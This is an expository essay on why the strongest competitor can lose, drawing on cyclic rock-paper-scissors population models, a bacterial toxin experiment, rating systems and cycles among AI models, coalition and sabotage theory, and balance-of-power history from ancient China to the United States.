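Suppose A eats B, B eats C and C eats A. If A attacks less, more of B survives. B then eats more of C, A's only predator. So A catches less prey but also has fewer predators.

The equations in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) show how these two effects balance. Each successful attack replaces one individual of the prey species with one of the attacker's, so the total population stays the same. If a, b and c are the three species' shares of the population, and k_A, k_B and k_C are their attack rates, then

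rate of change of a = a × (k_A × b − k_C × c)

and B and C have matching equations. A's share holds steady when k_A × b = k_C × c, and B's when k_B × c = k_A × a. Together these give

a : b : c = k_B : k_C : k_A

At this balance point, A's share depends on how fast its prey, B, attacks C. A's own attack rate determines the share of its predator, C:

| A's attack rate, compared with the other two | A's share | B's share | C's share |
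|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The same | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Twice as fast | 25% | 25% | 50% |

*Monitoring biodiversity on highly reactive rock-paper-scissors models* (Bazeia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) simulated three species on a grid. One species could attack all its neighbours at once, while the other two attacked one neighbour at a time. The first species became the scarcest of the three, and its predator became the most common.

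A species can't easily evolve out of this trap. Frean and Abraham point out that the most competitive individuals within a species still leave the most offspring. Evolution therefore makes the species attack faster, which reduces its population.

Other kinds of weakness don't bring the same benefit. *Weak species in rock-paper-scissors models* (Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin, 2021) found that when one species reproduced more slowly instead of attacking less, its population generally shrank slightly.

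In a finite population, the shares circle around the balance point, and chance events push them further from it until one species dies out. If A is the slowest attacker, C tends to be the scarcest and is the most likely to die out first, which leaves A alone with its prey. In Berr and colleagues' simulations, the slowest attacker was usually the survivor once the population exceeded about 100, and its chance of surviving approached certainty as the population grew.

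In cyclic competition, strength can be a disadvantage even when nobody targets the strongest species. The fastest attacker loses out because it removes the species that was limiting its own predator. In the truel, by contrast, the strongest player is in danger because its rivals choose to shoot at it.

### An experiment with three strains of bacteria

Very small populations follow a different rule. If there is only one individual of each species, the first kill settles the outcome. For example, when B kills C, A has no predator left and wins. A's chance of surviving is therefore B's attack rate divided by the sum of all three rates, and the species that preys on the fastest attacker is the most likely to survive. If A, B and C have attack rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, A survives 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. In a very large population with the same rates, A would be almost certain to survive.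 Berr and colleagues found that the small-population pattern holds for populations of up to about 20 individuals.

The winner of a cycle might thus be the weakest attacker or the enemy of the strongest, and these are sometimes the same species. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (Liao, Miano and colleagues, 2020) separated the two explanations with living bacteria. The researchers engineered three strains of *E. coli*, called Red, Green and Blue. Each made a different toxin and was immune to its own toxin and to one of the others. The strains grew at similar rates, but their toxins differed in strength. When two strains shared a plate, Red eliminated Green in less than five days, Green eliminated Blue in six, and Blue eliminated Red in seven.

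They then mixed all three strains in equal amounts and moved the bacteria to a fresh plate every day. Blue, which had the weakest toxin, took over at four of the five starting densities. At the fifth, a small patch of Green survived Red's first attack, and all three strains were still present when the experiment ended after 30 days. Blue also took over when a robot laid out the strains in a regular grid.

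But Blue was also the enemy of the strongest strain, Red. The researchers therefore swapped the immunity genes to reverse the cycle, so that Red killed Blue, Blue killed Green and Green killed Red. Green was now the enemy of the strongest strain, and Blue, which still had the weakest toxin, won again. In both versions, Blue killed its prey slowly, so the prey had time to wipe out the strain that threatened Blue.

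The researchers ran the experiment only once at each density. Blue's repeated wins, before and after the reversal, are good evidence that the effect is real in these strains, but they don't show how often to expect exceptions such as the 30-day coexistence. The researchers also ran a computer model 100 times for each combination of toxin strengths. Its results suggest that exceptions can be common, since the middle strain usually won when its toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest.

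### What changes the winner

In Liao and colleagues' model, the strongest strain, Red, never won when the strains started in an alternating grid. It could win when they started in concentric rings, with Red in the centre, Green around it and Blue on the outside. Green could then kill Blue before Blue reached Red, after which Red killed Green. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes a different experiment, in which three *E. coli* strains in a cycle spread outwards from a single drop. The fastest-growing strain died out, and the other two shared the edge of the colony.

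How much individuals move also affects which species is most likely to survive. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019), in *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, found that the weakest species was most likely to survive only on grids more than about 30 sites wide. When individuals moved more, the grid had to be about 110 sites wide. Venkat and Pleimling (2010), in *Mobility and asymmetry effects in one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors games*, placed three species along a line, with A attacking slightly faster than the other two. They varied only how often neighbouring A and B individuals swapped places. A, the strongest, was most likely to survive when swaps were rare, B when they were somewhat more common, and C when they were frequent.

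With four species, the weakest generally no longer has an advantage. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin simulated a loop of four species in which those on opposite sides also attacked each other (*Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*, 2020). When one species attacked less, its prey became the most common. Across all the cases they tried, weak species did about as well on average as strong ones.

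In a loop of four species, if those on opposite sides ignore each other, they usually survive or die out in pairs. The equations in *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (Durney, Case and colleagues, 2012) imply that in a large population, the surviving pair is the one whose attack rates have the larger product. If A, B, C and D attack at rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.04 for A and C and 0.06 for B and D. B and D therefore survive, while A, the strongest species, and C, the weakest, die out.

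### What a single rating hides

Leaderboards usually reduce the results of many matches to one number per player. The Elo system, widely used in chess, predicts each match from the difference between two ratings, with a gap of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. This works only if odds multiply. If A is a two-to-one favourite over B, and B is a two-to-one favourite over C, A must be a four-to-one favourite over C. Random-order duels meet this condition exactly, because the odds are the ratio of the players' marksmanship. A cycle can't meet it, because C is favoured over A even though A is favoured over B and B over C.

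Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors would all get the same Elo rating. Elo would predict a 50% chance for every match, although paper always beats rock. They also give a real example with three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value network" that judges positions and the other a "policy network" that suggests moves. The percentages are the first-named program's chance of winning:

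| Match | Actual result | Elo's prediction | Prediction with extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v. policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. It rates the policy version highest, although that version lost to the value version 70% of the time. The last column shows predictions from Balduzzi and colleagues' own system, which gives each program two more numbers to capture cycles and predicts the right favourite in all three matches.

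In a cycle, which player is rated highest can also depend on who else is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding copies of the opponents a player beats inflates its rating. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, adding a second scissors player would give rock the highest rating.

However, a poor fit to Elo does not prove a cycle. In the earlier example, if A beat C by three to one instead of four to one, no set of ratings would match all three results, but A would still be the best and C the worst. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are typically like this. To tell whether there is a cycle, a forecaster needs the results of each pairing as well as the ratings.

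### Cycles among AI models

Some apparent cycles among language models come from the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had AI models choose between the answers that other models gave to the same prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on about 4% of prompts when the models differed greatly in quality, and on 8% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging the same models, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in both cases. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all prompts, showed no cycles among the 20 models tested.

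Cycles do appear in people's preferences, but the known margins are tiny. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined seven sets of human votes on the output of text, image, video and search models. Four of the seven contained cycles. In one comparison of eight image generators, labelled A to H, people preferred B to D 52% of the time, D to C 52%, and C to B 51%. Chance alone could produce such margins, since it takes nearly 10,000 votes on a pair to distinguish 51% from an even split with 95% confidence.

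None of these cycles affected first place, because in all seven sets one model beat every other model head to head. Image generator A won between 60% and 74% of its comparisons with each rival. If coin flips had decided each matchup, there would be only about a 6% chance of one of the eight generators beating all the others. Among models that answer questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three. These models are well behind today's best, and each set includes only some of the models available at the time.

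Research on games also suggests that cycles are most common among strategies of middling quality and rarer among both the worst and the best, according to Xu and colleagues' summary of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020). The title refers to the shape of this pattern, which is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

For AI models, cycles are a reason to distrust small differences in the middle of a leaderboard more than the leader's position. But voters only compare answers, and the models don't act against each other. The much larger cycle among the Go programs came from direct play, where one program's style can exploit another's weakness. Preference votes therefore can't rule out large cycles among AI systems that attack one another.

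## Alliances and sabotage against the leader

In the truel, the two weaker players shoot at the strongest without agreeing to do so. Parties that can make agreements have more options, because they can pool their strength and decide in advance how to share the winnings. But the strongest can offer deals too, and allies may later become enemies, so agreements don't always leave the leader worse off.

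### Which two join forces

The sociologist Theodore Caplow gave an early answer in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956). He assumed that each of three people wants to control the others, and would rather control two than one. A stronger person can control a weaker one, and two allies add their strengths together. In Shenoy's mathematical version, from *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978), two allies who are together stronger than the third person both control that person, and the stronger ally also controls the weaker one.

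Suppose the three have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, so that any two outweigh the third. The middle player wants the weakest as its ally, because it would then control both of the others, whereas joining the strongest would give it control of only the weakest. The strongest would be the senior partner with either ally, and the weakest, which would be the junior partner with either, has no reason to prefer one. Caplow therefore predicted that the winning pair would include the weakest player, but did not predict which of the others would join it.

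Gamson, another sociologist, proposed a rule in 1961 that settles the question. People expect each partner to demand a share of the winnings in proportion to the strength it contributes, so a weaker partner asks for less. The weakest player can expect 2/5 of the prize from an alliance with the middle player but only 2/6 from one with the strongest. The middle player can expect 3/5 from an alliance with the weakest and 3/7 from one with the strongest. So the weakest and middle players are each other's first choice. The strongest player would also prefer to partner with the weakest, but neither of the others prefers the strongest. More generally, Gamson's rule favours the winning coalition with the least total strength.

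Vinacke and Arkoff had already tested Caplow's predictions with a board game in 1957. Each turn, the experimenter threw one die, and every player moved forward by the number thrown times their own weight. The first to reach home won 100 points. At any time, two players could form an alliance by agreeing how to split the prize. They then combined their weights and the spaces they had covered, and had to stay together until the game ended. Because everyone moved on the same throw, luck couldn't change the order, and the side with the most weight won.

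With weights of 4, 3 and 2, Shenoy reports these results from 90 games:

| Alliance | Combined weight | Shares under Gamson's rule | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and weakest | 5 | 60% and 40% | 59 |
| Strongest and weakest | 6 | 67% and 33% | 20 |
| Strongest and middle | 7 | 57% and 43% | 9 |
| None | – | – | 2 |

The alliance with the smallest combined weight was the most common, and the one with the largest was the rarest. The weaker a player was, the more often it was on the winning side. The weakest player was on it in 88% of games, the middle player in 76% and the strongest in 34%, including the two games it won alone. When the weights were 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players allied in 64 of 90 games.

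The reversal disappeared when one player outweighed the other two together. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the players formed no alliance in 60 of 90 games, and the strongest won alone. In another 22, the strongest shared the prize with an ally, though it was certain to win alone. In the remaining eight, the two weaker players allied but lost.

These games may exaggerate how badly a leader does. When any two players can win, a weight of 4 is worth no more in an alliance than a weight of 2. Players who understood this would treat all three as equals. In a thesis on this type of triad, Kline found that published experiments had conflicting results. In some, the two weaker players united and divided the prize in proportion to their weights. In others, all three pairs formed equally often and split the prize equally, which would put each player on the winning side two-thirds of the time. Kline argued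 that extraneous factors, such as a difference in status between the players, could have produced the results.

The strongest player can also attract an ally by offering a larger share of the points. Under Gamson's rule, the weakest gets 40 points from the middle player. The strongest could offer it 50 and keep 50, which is much better than being left out. The middle player can match that offer, but being able to make it at least gives the leader a chance, and in the 4/3/2 game the leader found a partner in 29 of 90 games. Vinacke and Arkoff's rules made this easier by forcing the winners to honour their agreement. Without such rules, an ally of the strongest player has to consider what will happen once their common rival is gone.

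### Coalitions that must survive their own quarrels

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) assumes that promises between allies are not binding. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. Any group with more than half of the survivors' power can then eliminate the other survivors. No party will join a coalition that would later eliminate it, so only stable coalitions can form. A coalition is stable if no smaller stable group inside it has more than half of its power.

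Allies divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so a member's share is larger when its partners are weaker. The coalition that forms is therefore the one with the least total power among those that can win and are stable, meaning that their members are safe from one another. Gamson's "cheapest winning coalition" is the same except that it doesn't require stability.

When two parties of unequal power are left, the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can eliminate the weaker. As a result, three parties with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all survive, because no two of them will unite. Gamson's rule predicts that the two weaker parties will unite against the strongest, but the weakest refuses because it needs the strongest as protection against the middle party, which would eliminate it once the strongest was gone. Neither of the weaker parties will join the strongest, since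 it would eliminate its partner afterwards.

If a fourth party with a power of 10 joins, the three weaker parties hold 12 of the 22 units, so together they can throw out the strongest. This is safe for them because it returns them to the standoff just described, where none of them can dominate the other two. They end up with 25%, 33% and 42% of the spoils.

The strongest party can't save itself by finding allies. Even 4 and 5 together have less power than it does, so any one or two parties that helped it would be its next victims. It might offer 5 half of the spoils instead of 42%, but 5 has no reason to believe the offer, though a weaker leader could make a more credible one.

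If the strongest party's power rises from 10 to 13, it holds 13 of 25 units and rules alone. The change is abrupt:

| Fourth party's power (the others have 3, 4 and 5) | Who survives | Fourth party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 3, 4 and the fourth party | 41% |
| 5.1 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 11.9 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 12.1 | The fourth party alone | 100% |

As in the truel, a party can lose by overtaking a rival, and the effect is just as fragile when the two are nearly equal. When the fourth party's power rises from 4.9 to 5.1, it becomes the ally that would take the largest share, so the others drop it to gain slightly larger shares themselves. The jump at 12 is more robust because above that point the fourth party is stronger than all the others combined.

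A leader can also be safe with much less than half of the power if its rivals have good reason to fear one another. Suppose four parties have powers of 2, 3, 6 and 7. The three weaker parties hold 11 of the 18 units and could throw out the strongest. But the party with 6 would then outweigh the other two combined, so they refuse to help it. Instead, the parties with 2, 6 and 7 throw out the party with 3. No member of that coalition outweighs the other two combined, and the strongest party gets the largest share, 47%.

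Adding an even stronger party can save one that would otherwise be eliminated. If a party with a power of 20 is added to four with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, those four hold 22 of the 42 units and could eliminate the newcomer. But the party with 10 refuses to take part because it knows the three weakest would turn on it next, and they can't beat the newcomer without it. None of the four dares to side with the newcomer either, because it would dominate any coalition it won with. All five therefore survive.

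In these examples, the leader's margin over second place is a poor guide to its safety. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the leader is thrown out despite having twice the power of its nearest rival, while with powers of 2, 3, 6 and 7 it survives despite being barely ahead. A forecaster needs to know the strength of every party and whether a coalition that removed the leader would be safe for all its members.

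The answers also depend on how well parties can commit to an alliance. If alliances were binding, as in the board game, 3 could safely join 4 against 5. Real alliances, including those between states, fall somewhere between fully binding and not binding at all. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's power, and that attackers lose nothing by eliminating a rival. If they do lose something, each ally would prefer the others to carry out the attack.

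### Sabotage without an agreement

Rivals can also weaken a leader without forming an alliance. Economists have studied this mainly where several employees compete for one promotion. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate act that damages a rival's chance of winning and takes effort or resources to carry out. One of its examples is Microsoft, which used to rank its employees against each other. Some withheld information from colleagues to stop them getting ahead.

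*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) models a contest for promotion in which at least three contestants choose how hard to work and how much to sabotage each rival. A contestant's output is what it produces by working, minus the damage its rivals do, plus or minus luck. The contestant with the highest output wins the promotion.

To win, a contestant has to beat all its rivals. It would probably have beaten a weak rival anyway, so it gains more by reducing the output of a strong one. Suppose sabotage takes the same effort and does the same damage against every rival. If A has a better chance of winning than B, C can improve its own chance without extra effort by moving some of its sabotage from B to A. It will keep doing so until A and B are equally likely to win. If all the contestants sabotage all their rivals, they end up with the same chance of winning,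 however much they differ in ability.

In this model, sabotage removes the leader's advantage but doesn't make the leader less likely to win than its rivals, because they have no reason to single it out once its chance is no better than theirs. In a truel, each shot either eliminates its target or does nothing, so rivals can't weaken the leader just enough to even the chances.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that the most able contestants are sabotaged more and may not have the best chance of promotion. In Chen's model, unlike Münster's, the damage from one attack depends on how much other sabotage the victim suffers. Sabotage therefore does not equalize the contestants' chances, and an able worker can lose to a less able one who is a skilled saboteur. In such a contest, a ranking by productive ability omits one of the skills that decide who wins. Similarly, in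 Münster's model, contestants who are easier to sabotage are less likely to win.

In Münster's model, the ablest contestant may still decide not to enter the contest. When everyone has the same chance of winning, it works harder than the others and, under common assumptions about the cost of effort, gains less than anyone else. If it stays out, the promotion goes to someone less able. A firm could prevent this by paying people to take part.

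The number of prizes also affects whom contestants sabotage. Hsueh's *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* shows that contests with a single prize often equalise the contestants' chances, whereas additional prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants. A contestant who can win something without beating the leader has less reason to attack the leader.

### Why rivals may do too little

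Sabotaging the leader helps all its rivals, but only the saboteur uses its own resources and risks punishment. Each rival would therefore like to free-ride, leaving the sabotage to the others. Münster notes that this problem grows with the number of contestants, and that a large contest may have no sabotage.

In one of Münster's examples, working harder helps a contestant against every opponent, while sabotage helps against only one. Each contestant therefore puts less into sabotage, relative to work, as the number of opponents grows. Nine equally able rivals do no more total damage, in proportion to the leader's output, than two would. With two rivals, sabotage can cancel out the leader's advantage if luck plays a large enough part and if working and sabotaging are no more than 1.6 times as hard for them as for the leader. That limit stays below 2 however many rivals there are.

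An alliance could in principle solve the problem by giving each member a share of the work. But sabotage usually breaks rules, so people do it in secret, which makes it hard for partners to check that everyone is contributing. Secrecy also protects the saboteurs, because a leader that doesn't know who attacked it can't retaliate.

Leaders can benefit from secrecy too. Münster assumes that contestants know one another well enough to identify the strongest, and suggests that firms keep contestants apart to make this harder. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which a visible ranking encouraged attacks. Participants received a fixed wage, so they gained no money by ranking higher, but they still paid to damage other people's results when they could see their relative performance.

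### Evidence from judo and other contests

People hide sabotage at work, so researchers often study it in sport, where referees record fouls. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) examined 1,422 fights from the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. They counted penalties for illegitimately hindering an opponent, for example by bending back a finger or fighting too defensively. Before 2009, the first penalty in a fight gave the opponent a small score. After a rule change, it brought only a warning.

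The average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. It had been falling before the new rule, so the rule is the likely cause. Penalties also decided more of the fights, 17% in 2009 compared with 11% in 2007.

Fighters committed more of these fouls against higher-ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more than higher-ranked ones. Both relationships were weak. The correlation between a fighter's fouls and the opponent's ranking was 0.15, so the opponent's ranking accounts for about 2% of the variation. Better fighters may also attack more, which would give their opponents more occasions to foul defensively.

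Judo can't show whether several rivals would all target the leader, because each fighter has only one opponent. It also leaves out free riding, since no third fighter benefits from a foul. Three-person experiments provide a closer test. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe one in which players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than those who were behind. The prospect of sabotage also gave players less reason to work hard in the early rounds. Some birds also attack the most impressive rival. Male satin bowerbirds build decorated structures to attract mates and often destroy each other's. When researchers added unusually many berries to some of these structures, those structures suffered more damage.

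In some contests, players have a reason to spare the leader. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models with several rounds in which players first sabotage the weak to eliminate them. In a knockout contest with four players, the strongest may interfere in the other semi-final to help the weaker player win, since that would make the final easier. If one player has an unbeatable lead before the last round, sabotage no longer has any purpose.

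*Competition penalty* (Chen and Lu, 2025) found that observers overestimated how much competitors would sabotage each other. The observers focused too much on what the winner would gain materially and too little on the competitors' wish to appear competent. A forecaster who considers only what rivals would gain by attacking a leader could make the same mistake.

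## Whether states combine against the strongest

According to balance-of-power theory, states treat a leading state that is growing stronger much as the weaker players in a truel treat the best shot. No higher authority protects states, so each must protect itself. A state strong enough to defeat all the others could take their territory or independence, so they have a reason to stop it while they still can. They can form alliances against it or build up their own armies and economies. Political scientists call both responses balancing.

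The most influential version of balance-of-power theory comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that balancing occurs whenever states want to survive and nobody rules over them, even if they neither want a balance of power nor agree to create one. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), quotes the political scientist Jack Levy's blunter summary that blocking coalitions either deter or defeat states that seek to dominate.

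Even if this is right, the strongest state need not be the least likely to survive. The theory rules out only that one state will dominate all the others. The strongest state could keep its lead for centuries without doing so, and balancing would protect it too if a rival tried to conquer everyone.

### Other ways to deal with a leader

States can free-ride on one another's efforts against a leader, as saboteurs can. John Mearsheimer calls this buck-passing, and argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that threatened great powers often prefer it. If it works, the leader and its opponent wear each other down while the buck-passer keeps its strength, much like the weakest duelist who fires into the air. But if the leader wins quickly, it gains land, people and taxes, and the buck-passer faces a stronger enemy and has lost a potential ally.

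Stephen Walt disagreed with Waltz, arguing in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats. He thought the threat a state poses depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive it seems. A strong but distant state may therefore attract allies who fear a weaker state nearby. Hui replies that if powerful states expand whenever they get the chance, power and threat amount to the same thing.

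States may also join the leader, which is called bandwagoning. Randall Schweller, another critic of Waltz, pointed out in the 1990s that many do so to share in the spoils. Each new ally makes the leader stronger and opposition less promising, which encourages more states to join.

### What the formal models protect

Game theorists have asked which of these responses would prevail if every state acted in its own interest. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled states that can attack one another and absorb the loser's resources. In this model, systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and three is in one sense the most stable number. Some distributions of power also lead to peace, and the more stable of these are unequal, so a peaceful system can have a clear leader.

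Weak states survive in Wagner's model partly because their attackers distrust each other. When two states divide a victim, each worries that its partner will take too much and become the next threat, so it may change sides before the victim is eliminated. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example. Binding agreements can make a system less stable because attackers who trust each other can eliminate the victim without this worry.

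Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. In models of this kind, a weak state can save itself by giving resources to the strongest. Suppose three states have resources of 5, 4 and 3, and any state or coalition with more than half of the total can take what it wants from the rest. The two stronger states threaten to divide the weakest between them. The weakest can stop them by giving 1 unit to the strongest, which then holds exactly half of the 12 units.

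Once the strongest state holds half the resources, it can neither defeat the other two together nor be defeated by them. It would need an ally to gain more, but neither of the others will help, since the helper would be its next victim. The strongest has no reason to refuse the gift, because its partner in an attack on the weakest would not have let it pass half either, and the gift gets it there without a war. The weakest state loses a third of its resources instead of all of them. It could have given resources to the middle state instead, but raising that state to half would have taken 2 units rather than 1.

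The weakest state here helps the strongest, unlike the weakest duelist. Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with noticing this possibility, and adds that it works only if the other attacker, the middle state, has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise the middle state can make a counter-offer to avoid losing its share of the spoils, and it and the weakest state will prefer to unite against the strongest.

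The solution is also precarious. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, points out that gaining territory can later make a state militarily stronger. If the weak state gives slightly too much, or if the strongest later grows faster than its rivals, the strongest will pass the halfway mark and nobody will be able to stop it.

In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the states' shares of power change only because some economies do better than others. In the example, when the three states' resources were 5, 4 and 3, all three could survive, but their shares were not secure. At 6, 4 and 2, both their survival and their shares are secure.

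Preserving weak states is therefore different from defeating the strongest, and balancing may do neither. If four states have resources of 4, 4, 4 and 1, any two of the larger ones have a majority without the smallest, and the smallest can't give any one of them a majority. No coalition needs it, so the balance among the others doesn't protect it. Rivalry among Prussia, Russia and Austria similarly failed to protect Poland in the late eighteenth century. The three cooperated to divide Polish territory until none was left.

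### How often states have balanced

Modern Europe provides the best evidence for the theory, but only on land. Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) compares European alliances with alliances in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. States often combined against a power that threatened to dominate Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more concentrated power was in the global system, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were. States allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than they allied against it.

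Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. This supports Walt's view that states respond to threats. It also means a forecaster can't predict opposition from the size of a lead alone, because the kind of lead affects whether other states oppose the leader or side with it.

Scholars developed the theory to explain Europe, so European history can't show that it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), both from a joint research project, therefore looked at older and non-European systems. The second work, a book, has eight case studies, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas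 before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

Waltz claimed in 1993 that domination leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Kaufman and his co-editors conclude that non-European evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. Assyria, Rome and a unified China each came to dominate the states around them. According to a review on a personal blog, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), their book finds balancing played a role only about half of the time.

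The eight case studies are strong evidence against a universal law that states combine against the strongest, since a few clear failures are enough to refute one. They are a poor guide to the odds in any particular case, because the sample is small, two of the studies concern Rome, and the systems differed greatly in technology, distance and government.

Counting how often states ally against the strongest also doesn't show how often power stays divided. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and found strong evidence against the idea that power naturally tends towards balance. Nexon separates theories about why states balance from theories about why power ends up evenly spread. States can unite against the strongest state and lose, and power can stay divided without any alliance, for example because distant conquests cost more than they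 bring in.

Systems with exactly three great powers come closest to the truel. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three of them and argues that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and that three-power systems are more warlike than others. The alliances did not lead to the same result each time:

- In third-century China, Shu and Wu allied against Wei, the strongest of the Three Kingdoms. Wei conquered Shu anyway, and Jin, the dynasty that replaced Wei, conquered Wu.
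- In sixth-century China, Northern Qi was at first the strongest. Northern Zhou conquered it in 577, and Zhou's successor, the Sui dynasty, went on to conquer Chen, the third power.
- In the eastern Mediterranean of the third century BCE, none of the three kingdoms that grew out of Alexander's empire eliminated another.

The strongest power's side won in one case, a weaker power's side won in another, and all three powers survived in the third. Three cases are too few to say which result is normal, but they show that an alliance against the strongest power doesn't determine which powers will outlast the others.

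### How Qin conquered its six rivals

Balancing worked in ancient China for more than three centuries before it failed. According to Hui, five states tried and failed to dominate the others after 656 BCE. Some met opposing alliances, while others overreached or broke up from within. But in 221 BCE a sixth state, Qin, finished conquering the rest.

Qin was originally one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BCE, it introduced universal military conscription, gave land to all registered men and taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and extended its administration down to individual households. Other states had tried similar reforms, but Qin's went further and allowed it to raise larger armies and govern the land it conquered.

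Qin started more wars as it grew stronger. In the three centuries before the reforms, it started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of them. Its targets responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage.

The six rivals knew about balancing and had a name for it, *hezong*, the uniting of the weak against the strong. But they also wanted one another's land. Of the 95 wars, 27 involved attacks among the six, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting another. Hui notes that this count understates how often they fought one another, because it leaves out wars among states that had already lost their great-power status.

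The rivals also disagreed about whom to fear. For decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin, which did not catch up with it until 288 BCE. Qin then helped to turn the other states against Qi, and in 284 BCE an alliance crushed it. Like the weaker players in a truel, the coalition had attacked the strongest, but Qin, the second strongest, benefited most. Qin grew stronger with each victory, and by the time it was clearly the greatest threat, most of the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

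Qin also broke alliances through deception and bribery. In 312 BCE it was still weaker than Qi and Chu, which were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi, but after Chu did so, it received only 6. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost, and Qi did not help. In 260 BCE, after failing for two years to defeat Zhao, Qin bribed officials there to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and then won a crushing victory. In 247 BCE an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin paid officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king removed him, the alliance dissolved, and the six states never formed another effective one.

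By 257 BCE Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. The alliance of 247 BCE still defeated Qin, so even that lead did not make the outcome certain. Han and Wei had been giving up land without a fight, which strengthened Qin but did not keep them safe. Qin conquered its rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE. Rebellions brought down the Qin dynasty in 206 BCE, only 15 years after its last conquest of a rival.

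Hui uses this history to reinterpret Europe's. Early modern kings who tried to dominate the continent hired expensive mercenaries, borrowed money they could not repay and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but weakened the state, so modest opposition was enough to stop them. Napoleonic France, which had conscription and officials chosen on merit, came much closer to dominating Europe. If Hui is right, Europe's long history without a single dominant state is weaker evidence for the strength of coalitions than it seems, because the coalitions mostly faced weak attackers. But it is easy to conclude that a reform strengthened a state once we know that the state won, so the explanation needs to be tested on cases whose outcomes did not shape it.

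### Why few states balanced against the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable power. Waltz's theory implied that other states would combine against it, and in 2000 he still called the situation "unnatural". Layne, a critic of American primacy, describes a seemingly ironclad rule of modern history that dominant states provoke opposing coalitions and lose to them. But in the years after the Soviet collapse, the other major powers formed no military alliance against the United States, and many remained its allies.

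One explanation is that the American lead was too large. In a 1999 passage quoted in *Unrest Assured*, William Wohlforth argued that no state would be able to challenge the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades. He also thought such a lead would encourage cooperation, because no state would be competing for first place. On this view, rivals are most likely to balance against a leader that is strong enough to worry them but weak enough for them to stop.

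Scholars who favour American primacy argue that other states had little reason to oppose the United States because its dominance was benign. Levy and Thompson's evidence is broadly consistent with this view, since the United States is a leading sea power and most other great powers have not feared that it would annex them.

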